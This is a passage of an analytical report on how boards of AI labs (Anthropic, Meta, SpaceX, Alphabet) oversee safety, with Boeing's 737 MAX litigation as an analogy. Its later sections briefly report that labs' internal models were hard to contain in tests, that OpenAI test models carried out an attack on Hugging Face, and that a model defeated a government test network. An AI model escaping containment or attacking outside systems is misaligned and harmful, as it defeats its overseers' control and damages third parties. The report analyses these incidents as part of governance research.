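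The employees could also refuse. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need them, they are the only group that can stop the founders from overruling the trust. Because votes are linked to charitable pledges, people who have promised to give their shares away have more weight. They may worry less about the share price, though they may still care how much their charities receive. Whether the employees would support the trustees would depend largely on what they knew about the danger and whether they trusted the trustees or the founders to describe it honestly.

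### The safety and risk committee

The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL lists Narasimhan and Liddell as members. The trust elected both, as well as Hastings, the lead independent director. A lead independent director can speak for the outside directors when the chair is an executive, and Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is one.

Narasimhan's background is relevant because drug companies have to abandon products when trials go badly, even after years of work and heavy spending. He therefore has long experience of holding back something that investors want. But a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Anthropic has no such regulator, so two directors with other work to do would have to judge the managers' evidence themselves. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee now has two AI researchers.

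It is also uncertain who makes the final decision on a release. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear on this, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board. OpenAI's committee has a much clearer power to halt a release, which California's attorney general can enforce in court. Anthropic's directors could still stop a model, because a board has authority over the company's managers whether or not a document mentions models, but they would have to know that a release was coming and choose to intervene.

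Because the founders hold most of the general votes, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and can skip some requirements for independent directors. According to Financial Express, it expects to do so only for the committee that nominates directors. The audit and pay committees have only independent directors. Under the exemption, insiders can help propose new directors, although the trust still elects its own.

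### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It then raised the offer to 980 million at $83, and the banks used their option to buy another 147 million, according to Anthropic (2026). Investors paid about $93.5 billion, of which roughly $91.6 billion went to Anthropic before fees and the rest to existing stockholders.

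The prospectus warned these buyers that the company's public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to stockholders, but they still paid more than the top of the expected range. This is weak evidence against Axios' earlier suggestion that some investors would pay less for a PBC, though nobody knows what they would have paid for an ordinary company with the same business. The price could also mean that investors do not expect Anthropic to put its public purpose ahead of their near-term returns very often.

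The listing reduced some of the pressure on the board. Hart and Zingales feared that a bidder would buy a principled company and drop its principles. A bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic, including the founders', would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic also has less need to please investors in a future funding round, because the proceeds of the listing added to its already large reserves.

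The other sources of pressure remain, and some are stronger. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly nine times what it raised in the offering. Google and Amazon, which supply much of that power, hold Class N shares without ordinary votes. The Legal 500 reports that Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to buy $30 billion and $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, respectively, while regulators were reviewing the prospectus. A company that is both a creditor and an indispensable supplier can put pressure on Anthropic without a vote.

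Employees can now see the value of their shares every day. Insiders at most newly listed companies can't sell for 180 days, but Anthropic's terms release shares in stages. Directors, officers and some employees could sell some of their shares from the first day, and larger amounts become available after the company reports earnings. The founders can sell some shares after the results for the first quarter of 2027. If the board held back an important model shortly before one of those dates, the share price might fall before thousands of people had their first chance to sell.

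Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and commentators treated this as a disappointment. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker-than-hoped growth partly to a period when customers preferred OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to several of Anthropic's models. He also mentions problems with the way Anthropic's Fable model retains data. A safety delay of a few months could put Anthropic behind its competitors and have a very similar effect on its revenue.

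### Decisions that cost something

In February 2026, before the listing, Anthropic withdrew its most demanding safety promise. Its safety framework had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones.

The argument is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and they would not stop if it did. But every lab can say the same about itself, and if all of them do, nobody stops. A promise to pause was also useful before anyone had to keep it, because directors could have pointed to it when managers asked for an exception. OpenAI's committee had no such rule when it considered Astra.

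Anthropic kept to the new position in its prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. It has meanwhile circulated a draft AI bill in Congress. Anthropic is still free to pause but has no obligation to do so. Public benefit corporation law and the warnings to investors both protect that freedom.

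The trust could not have blocked the change in February, because its directors did not yet have a majority. If its trustees or directors objected, they did so privately.

Two months later, in April, Anthropic gave up some revenue for safety by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting the model on general sale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos was the first model to defeat its small, weakly defended test network. This is the clearest case of restraint in Anthropic's recent record, and it happened without the old commitment. A restricted release is also the easiest kind of restraint for a company to accept. It still brings in some customers and shows other potential customers what the model can do, while a pause in training would give rivals time to catch up.

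In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, its first major launch since the trust's directors gained a board majority in April. They had lost that majority in May, when Kreps resigned and left them with three of the six occupied seats. The three may have supported the release, and nothing suggests a divided vote. But if they had all opposed it, they could not have stopped it unless one of the Amodeis or Razavi joined them.

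When Anthropic went public in November, Dario Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary. Public stockholders cannot vote him out, so he has more power to keep such a pledge than most chief executives, but neither they nor the public can make him keep it. The trust's directors could try, but they would need four votes and an independent view of how long is necessary.

### "Not a safe AI company"

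On 18 November, the day before trading began, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The statement's organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

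Some of the signatories want AI development to go faster, so they presumably signed for different reasons than the safety researchers did. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many people share any particular criticism. Mowshowitz thinks the central accusation holds up fairly well when checked against Anthropic's own words. He describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

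Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible. Lawyers and regulators shape every prospectus, and The Legal 500 found that Anthropic's drafts also grew more restrained about commercial success. Still, a company that expected to make large sacrifices would have had good reason to tell investors before they bought shares, since the warning would make later complaints easier to answer.

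According to Morley and colleagues, the founders reply that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This may be true, and it explains why the company competes so hard. It also makes the trust's work very difficult, because if staying ahead is itself a safety measure, a director can support almost any release in good conscience and a trustee has no obvious point at which to object.

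On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

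OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports that last point, because it came from models OpenAI was still testing. It also means that a board that votes only on releases would act too late to prevent such an attack.

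Axios relied on insiders, and "many" could describe a small part of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300. But if a large group of employees now thinks the strongest models are too dangerous to release, they might support a board that held one back. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, by contrast, employees used their power to defeat the directors. Anthropic employees' Class E votes could then keep the founders from overruling the trust, although those votes give employees no direct say on whether to release a model.

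## Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet: boards under controlling founders

Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet are listed companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. These shares give Mark Zuckerberg control of Meta and Elon Musk control of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes together at Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind. None of the three companies has an equivalent of the trust that shares control of Anthropic with its founders, or of the nonprofit that OpenAI's managers answer to, at least formally.

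Meta sells Class A shares to the public, and these carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg votes nearly all of them. At the May 2026 shareholder meeting, Class B made up 16% of the shares represented but 66% of the votes, by the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes of all outstanding shares. Every director stands for election each year, so he can vote out any of them at the next annual meeting without the support of any other shareholder.

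Zuckerberg can also keep a director who lacks majority support among the other shareholders. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won 83% of the vote in May. *Meta AGM Results*, a recalculation by the newsletter corpgov, puts his support at 45% without Zuckerberg's shares. Elkann had missed more than a fifth of the previous year's meetings, and Meta attributed his absences to unavoidable conflicts.

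### What independent directors can still do

Like Anthropic, Meta counts as a controlled company, so it does not need a mostly independent board, but it has one anyway (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control*, 2026). Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, classifies 11 of the 12 directors as independent. They include the chief executives of the payments company Stripe, the delivery company DoorDash and Ultimate Fighting Championship, and none works as an AI researcher.

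Meta's independent directors can question managers, hire their own advisers, refuse to approve a large purchase and resign in public. They could also legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he would still have the votes to elect a new board, which could reinstate him without any of the threats that brought Altman back to OpenAI. The directors' influence therefore depends on his willingness to listen to them.

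Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) made one committee mainly responsible for helping the board oversee product compliance, including young users' well-being and the development of AI. Since Meta reorganised its committees in 2025, an audit and privacy committee has covered product and regulatory compliance, and a risk and strategy committee has covered the main business risks. The audit and privacy committee presumably inherited the AI work, but the short descriptions that Meta gives shareholders do not mention dangerous capabilities in AI models. Nor do they mention any power to stop a release, which OpenAI's committee has.

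In a letter to shareholders, Robert Kimmitt, Meta's lead independent director, said the board had overseen managers' work on youth safety and on AI strategy, including frontier models. He didn't mention any decision that the directors changed. Boards seldom disclose such changes, so this is weak evidence that the directors never made one.

### Five child-safety proposals

Shareholders who thought the board was doing too little could put proposals to the annual meeting. Each year from 2021 to 2024, a child-safety proposal won a majority of the votes cast by shareholders outside management: 56%, 57%, 54% and 59%. Zuckerberg's votes defeated all four. These figures come from *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a campaign document by Proxy Impact, which supports the proposals. The requests were modest. One of the earlier proposals,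 reproduced in PRI's *Child safety online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asked the board to publish a report with targets and figures that outsiders could use to judge whether harm to children was falling.

The 2026 proposal instead asked for a study of whether Meta could tie senior executives' pay to child safety. Proxy Impact had a reasonable case. Meta lists progress on "societal issues" among the four priorities that guide bonuses, but it cited revenue, user growth, wearable devices and AI to explain its 2025 bonuses. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing platforms that harmed young people. The same day, Meta disclosed share awards worth up to $900 million for some executives, who will receive the full amount only if the company's value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. The board responded to the proposal by saying that its pay committee was best placed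 to design executives' pay and that the existing plan already encouraged executives to act on company priorities.

The proposal failed badly, and this time Zuckerberg's votes did not decide the result. The newsletter's recalculation removes his roughly 3.4 billion votes from the count:

| Proposal, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
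| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Study linking pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Outsiders have to estimate the last column because Meta does not publish separate results for each share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to demand those results, and corpgov estimates that most of the other shareholders agreed.

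Support for action on child safety apparently fell from 59% to 11% in two years, even though two juries had just found against Meta. Much of the drop is probably because the later proposal concerned pay, which many investors prefer to leave to directors. Pay would also have been an odd way to influence Zuckerberg, the person who mattered most, because he takes a salary of $1 and no bonus. But proposals on human rights, climate and antisemitism did poorly too. Meta's other shareholders clearly wanted more votes for themselves, but they were much less interested in using them to tell the company how to handle a particular harm.

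The Straits Times linked the settlement of August 2026 to Meta's years of resistance to shareholder activists. The order of events suggests a connection, but the activists' proposals asked only for reports, so Meta could have complied with all of them without changing its products. If Meta's safety measures were not working, yearly figures might have shown the directors this earlier.

### Who sued Meta, and what it agreed to

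In October 2023, 29 states sued Meta in a federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had broken state laws against deceptive business practices by designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young people while misleading the public about the dangers. They also alleged that it had broken the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting data on children under 13. Meta disputed both claims, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026).

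The trial opened on 18 August 2026. Jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from employees who had studied how teenagers used its tools. The states' lawyers expected to call Zuckerberg, but Meta settled on 26 August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reported.

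The reported $18 billion total combines two agreements. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas under a separate deal, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Only $12.19 billion of the larger sum is certain. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) explains that Meta owes the rest only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments.

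Meta has ten years to pay the settlement. Even the full amount comes to about $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and its shares rose about 1% on the day, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Florida did not join, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts". New Mexico had gone to trial alone and won about $942 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. California, with roughly 18 times as many people, is guaranteed only $1.5 billion from the settlement.

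The changes to the products may cost Meta more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main ones for users under 18:

- The apps will stop after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the limits.
- Notifications will be off by default at night and during school hours.
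- Meta may not show them counts of likes or offer filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a feed that no algorithm has tailored to them.
- Meta must answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

Meta must also do more to detect children who lie about their age, and it may not make misleading statements about its safety features.

The ban on cosmetic filters shows what the court order added to Meta's own oversight. According to Proxy Impact, which cites press coverage of the allegations, internal research connected such filters with poor self-image among teenagers in 2021, and Zuckerberg rejected a formal proposal to ban them. If that is right, somebody inside Meta noticed the problem and proposed a remedy but could not overrule the founder. Five years later a court imposed the ban, and Zuckerberg's power to outvote shareholders and replace directors does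 not let him overturn a court judgment.

### Nothing new for the directors

The terms impose obligations on Meta as a company, and neither the states' joint motion nor California's account of the terms mentions any new duty for its board. Meta must bring in an independent auditor with wide access to information, who will report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The auditor may well brief the directors, but the announced terms do not give the directors a part in supervising the auditor's work.

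The states could have asked for reports to Meta's board. California obtained a separate $50 million judgment over Facebook users' privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and it requires reports to both the board and the attorney general, according to PPC Land. Such a duty would make it harder for directors to say later that nobody had told them about a problem. It would also strengthen any claim that they had ignored a warning, as Boeing's shareholders alleged after the 737 MAX crashes. It would not help directors overrule Zuckerberg, and perhaps the states preferred an auditor who does not depend on his votes for a seat.

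If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the settlement will cut Meta's daily limit for minors to one hour and lengthen the night-time block. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the rising payments as an apparent attempt to reduce the competitive harm to Meta if its rivals refuse. Labs that say they can slow down only together could accept similar terms, with minimum limits that apply immediately and stricter ones once the others join.

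But the case has a serious weakness as a model for AI safety. The states took nearly three years to get from complaint to judgment, and they relied on evidence that large numbers of children had already been harmed. A lawsuit that slow can correct a product that does damage gradually, but it would come too late for the sudden and irreversible accidents that frontier labs describe.

### SpaceX and Alphabet

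Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than Zuckerberg's at Meta. Before SpaceX listed its shares in 2026, the heads of three public pension systems, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, objected to its plans in *Letter to SpaceX re*. They expected Musk to have about 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity. They called the structure more restrictive than Meta's or Alphabet's because only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares could remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or from the board. Fortune (2026) found that the registration statement of 20 May contained every provision they had criticised.

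Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, according to a letter from CII (2026), an association of large investors. Musk holds most of that class and most of the total vote, so he also decides who fills the other seats. In most companies with two classes of shares, the directors can at least try to dismiss the founder. SpaceX appears to have removed that possibility, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. If SpaceX's directors believed that Musk was about to release a dangerous xAI model, they could not dismiss him the way OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

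SpaceX told investors that it would use the exemptions for controlled companies, so it needs neither a mostly independent board nor independent committees for pay and nominations. It must still have an audit committee of independent directors. The Star reports that SpaceX may appoint more independent directors than the rules require. It also reports that insiders hold a majority of board seats at only 3% to 4% of the companies in a broad index of American shares.

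It is unconfirmed whether any board committee at SpaceX or Alphabet is responsible for AI safety. Either company may have given the task to its audit committee, since audit committees often take on risks that no other committee covers. Neither board is widely known to have delayed or stopped an AI model on safety grounds. Directors could have done so privately, but investors and the public have no record to judge them by, not even limited evidence like Kolter's testimony about two delays at OpenAI.

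### Can a secure founder afford caution?

Meta's board defends the extra votes by arguing that they let directors and managers concentrate on the long term. This is a serious argument for AI companies. Suppose a lab's tests suggest that its next model is dangerous, and a proper investigation would take a year. An ordinary chief executive who waited might lose the job as the share price fell, while Zuckerberg or Musk could wait and keep theirs. Anthropic's founders gave a similar reason for the special share that secures their control.

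When Meta's shares fell 8% after the two verdicts of March 2026, investors still had no means of removing Zuckerberg, which supports the premise. But he was equally secure when he made the decisions that critics complain about. According to Proxy Impact, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Meta had loosened the safeguards on its AI chatbots to attract more use, and that Zuckerberg had overruled staff who objected. Fear of dismissal by shareholders cannot explain that choice. Competition with other chatbots might, and extra votes don't protect a founder from competitors. A founder's wealth also consists largely of the company's shares, so a fall in their price still reduces it.

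Taking away the extra votes would not obviously make Meta safer either. About 85% of its other shareholders' votes favoured one vote per share in May 2026, but only 11% favoured even a study of tying executive pay to child safety. With equal votes, those investors could have removed a reckless founder, but also a cautious one who held back a profitable model for a year.

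## Boeing after the 737 MAX: directors under a legal duty to oversee

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue the directors. In Delaware, one ground is the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a system for reporting central risks and to heed its warnings. AI laws are too new to show whether legal pressure improves a board's oversight, but the record at Boeing is longer. One of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Shareholders, prosecutors and Congress all demanded changes, and the board reorganised its oversight of safety, but in January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight.

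### What a shareholder must prove

The duty dates from a case about Caremark, a health care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state laws. The government investigated the company for four years, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the violations. Allen (1996), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that adequate reports on legal compliance reach them. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

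Later rulings held that directors can breach the duty in two main ways, by failing to set up any reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one they have, for example by doing nothing about a clear warning, which the courts call a red flag. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explains that both are hard to prove because the directors must have known they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for knowing failures of this kind, which its courts treat as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty.

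Shareholders who want to sue directors also face a procedural obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any damages and its board normally decides whether to sue. To sue without the board's consent, shareholders must set out specific facts showing that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must do this before they can question any witnesses, so they depend heavily on minutes and other internal records that Delaware law lets them request.

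Shareholders won their most important victory against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company. Listeria in its products made many people ill and killed three, and the company had to recall everything it sold. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit go ahead because the board had allegedly set up no system to monitor food safety, according to the law firm Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019). The opinion, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), left directors wide discretion over the design of such a system but required them to make a good-faith effort to have one. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but the court answered that managers' compliance with regulations did not mean that the directors were monitoring safety.

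Blue Bell's directors were overseeing a risk that the law already regulated. Delaware's courts treat such risks differently from business risks, because directors may decide how much commercial risk to accept but may not decide to break the law. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that calls business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks "black and white".

After hackers used software made by SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, shareholders sued the company's directors over weak security. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. It reasoned that how hard a company tries to stop criminals is a business decision unless a statute or regulation requires more. The judge added that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

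### Boeing's board before and after the crashes

According to the shareholders' complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, did not discuss safety on a regular schedule, and gave managers no standing instructions to report on it. The 737 MAX's new flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Some employees had raised concerns about the aircraft, but these did not reach the directors. After the first crash, the board allegedly treated the matter largely as a public relations problem and did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft until the second crash.

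In September 2021 Zurn refused to dismiss the claim against the directors. She applied the Blue Bell ruling almost directly, since an aircraft maker depends on safe aircraft as much as a food company depends on safe food. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft in the United States, had approved the 737 MAX, but that approval did not excuse the directors from monitoring safety themselves. The parties settled two months later, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

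The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million, the largest sum ever in a suit of this kind in that court, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* by Lieff Cabraser, which represented the shareholders. The directors' insurers paid all of it, according to HeraldNet's *Insurers for several current and former Boeing board members will pay millions*. The shareholders' lawyers asked for nearly $30 million of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. The suit did not compensate the families of the people who died.

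This is a weak financial deterrent to directors. The crashes probably hurt their reputations more than their finances, and eight of the 13 directors on the board at the time were due to leave by January 2022.

The settlement's other terms changed who sat on the board and what directors would be told. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep at least three such directors, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. The chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer had to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, and for five years an ombudsperson would take employees' safety concerns. Zurn lists the committee among the settlement's reforms, but the board had voluntarily created it in August 2019, five months after the second crash, and the settlement made it binding.

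In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA had long let Boeing employees carry out some of the agency's checks on Boeing aircraft. The Act required the FAA to approve the people who did this work, barred managers from interfering with them and protected employees who reported safety violations. Manufacturers had to disclose critical information about new systems such as the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The Act also required the FAA to make large manufacturers run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. These duties fell on manufacturers and the FAA, and the Act created no new liability for directors.

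In January 2021 Boeing also settled a criminal charge over the FAA's evaluation of the 737 MAX. It agreed with prosecutors to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to improve its compliance program.

The reformed board paid far more attention to safety. Zurn records that it met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety every time. The Aerospace Safety Committee, composed of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers aimed to inform the board or committee of a significant safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. OpenAI's public rules for escalating warnings set no such deadline for telling its directors.

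### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 took off from Portland, Oregon. At about 15,000 feet it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. The pilots landed safely. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News.

The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory from its supplier Spirit AeroSystems with defective rivets. Workers removed four bolts and opened the door plug so that the rivets could be replaced, then closed it without putting the bolts back. None of the workers there that day had experience opening and closing one. They did not record the removal or arrange an inspection, so nothing in the paperwork showed that the bolts needed checking.

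The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to give factory workers "adequate training, guidance and oversight" (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" failures in its process for removing parts. Boeing's safety management system was still voluntary at the time and, in the NTSB's view, inadequate. The FAA did not issue a rule requiring such systems until April 2024, more than three years after Congress told it to.

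Boeing's directors responded quickly after the panel came off. Their safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week. A factory inspection followed on 18 January, and some committee members planned to take part.

But the FAA imposed the costliest measures. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours. On 24 January it stopped Boeing's planned expansion of 737 MAX production and capped output at 38 aircraft a month. In March it completed an audit that identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules at Boeing and Spirit, and gave Boeing 90 days to submit a plan to correct them. The cap would stay until the FAA was satisfied. Boeing also agreed to buy Spirit, partly to improve the quality of its fuselages.

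The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to a felony, but a federal judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 prosecutors instead agreed not to pursue the case, on terms that included another $444.5 million for the crash victims' families.

### What the directors had been told

Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed their claims. They had devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports to the board and its committees, arguing that nearly every report was a red flag. The directors knew that the workforce had become less experienced during the pandemic, that Spirit was delivering faulty parts and that workers were leaving tools and debris inside aircraft. Zurn classed many of these as business risks. Others, such as the debris, had nothing to do with the missing bolts, and a warning counts only if it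 concerns something similar to what later went wrong.

The reports on record-keeping came closest to the actual failure. Workers had been certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and directors learned from the 2023 compliance report that the number of such cases had stayed "steady" since 2021 despite new training and other measures. Zurn found that managers were working on the problem and that the board did not have to step in. This follows from the legal test, because directors may be too patient with a plan that isn't working without acting in bad faith. The ruling does not decide whether the board oversaw safety well, and a careful director could have asked why two years of effort had achieved so little.

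The FAA had also acted repeatedly since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts, the process that failed in the blowout. The board's compliance reports mentioned letters and notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about. In the first suit, the directors' ignorance helped the shareholders because it suggested that the board had no reporting system. Boeing later had such a system, and a gap in the information directors received through it became part of their defence.

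OpenAI's directors would probably benefit in the same way. No public evidence shows that the three warnings before the Hugging Face break-in reached them, and a shareholder would struggle to argue that a company with a safety committee had no system for overseeing safety. The directors would be more exposed to liability if a similar incident happened now, because the whole board knows about the first.

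The shareholders also argued that the board had put profit ahead of safety by approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. In December 2022 managers had presented staffing, quality, suppliers and factory conditions as risks to the planned rate, and had moved the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. Zurn treated the delay as evidence of good faith and the targets as a business decision. She compared Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly broken mine safety laws knowingly to save money, and few boards would leave a record like that.

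Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Skadden and Wachtell Lipton, which both advise large companies, see it as consistent with existing law. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) calls it a clear statement of long-standing law, and Wachtell Lipton reads it as reaffirming that liability depends on bad faith. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* finds it narrower than other recent decisions. Both readings could be right, since the formal test is the same but Zurn applied it strictly to a board that had received a great many warnings.

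A federal court in Virginia has been more receptive to claims about what Boeing told investors, refusing to dismiss two suits that allege misleading statements, including a claim on the company's behalf about its safety oversight. Zurn held that those claims concern disclosure and do not prove anything about the oversight. Anthropic became subject to the same disclosure rules for listed companies in November 2026. Its directors may therefore face more legal risk from overstating the company's safety work than from supervising it poorly.

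### Would an AI law widen the duty?

Because courts treat legal risk differently from business risk, AI statutes could also expand what directors must oversee. Suppose criminals use a lab's model to attack a hospital. Without a relevant law, the amount the lab spent on preventing misuse looks like the business decision in the SolarWinds case. If a statute requires the lab to take certain precautions, its directors have to monitor whether managers take them, even if the statute doesn't mention directors. Shareholders can sue if the directors consciously ignore violations.

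Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* comes close to this argument. It relates the duty of oversight to SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also goes further by arguing that boards already face legal exposure if their companies use AI that improves itself. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) similarly argues that the duty applies to companies that rely on AI tools, even where no AI statute applies.

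Those broader claims are difficult to reconcile with the Boeing ruling. A risk can be enormous and still count as a business risk if no law governs it. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), Delaware's courts expect boards to focus on the risks most critical to the business, particularly in heavily regulated industries. Safety is critical to a frontier lab, but the industry is lightly regulated. A lab whose directors had no system for learning about safety problems would be a better test, because lacking one exposed Blue Bell's directors to liability. The large labs' boards all have some committee or reporting process that could cover safety, so such a case may never arise.

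The narrower claim, that a statute strengthens the duty, is more convincing, and cybersecurity offers some support for it. In a 2021 case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a Delaware judge wrote that as the law on cybersecurity advances, "corporate governance must evolve". The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* applies the passage to AI. But Marriott's directors won the case. Although they had received reports about weaknesses in the company's security, the court did not accept that these were red flags.

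The content of the statute would also matter. If a law requires a lab to follow its own safety framework, the directors must watch for breaches of rules the company wrote. If the framework sets no safeguards for a model, as with OpenAI's before GPT-6 Astra, they have little to check a release against. Lawyers might even advise a lab to keep its framework vague, because managers could break a precise promise and directors could later be accused of ignoring the breach. A law that set minimum safeguards would avoid this problem.

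Some directors would not face a Delaware suit at all. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Skadden notes that other states are trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors. At public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI, shareholders need a minimum stake to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. That minimum probably would not apply to an oversight claim, which is a different kind of suit. If so, a small shareholder could bring one, but would still have to prove bad faith.

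### What carries over from aviation

Boeing's history supports the view that legal pressure can make directors look for safety problems. After the crashes, the directors had more expertise and far more information, and they discussed safety at every meeting. The history is weaker evidence that legal pressure makes directors act. The board knew of serious manufacturing problems and could have slowed production further, but it was the FAA that capped it.

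The blowout alone does not show that the reforms failed, because no board can check every bolt and one accident without deaths cannot show whether Boeing's aircraft had become safer overall. Aviation has a way to find out, since airlines count flights and accidents, investigators publish causes, and engineers broadly agree on how to test a part. AI researchers have no comparable count of safe and unsafe use, and they still disagree about what many of their tests measure. A lab's directors could therefore receive as many reports as Boeing's did and be much less able to tell a serious warning from a routine one.

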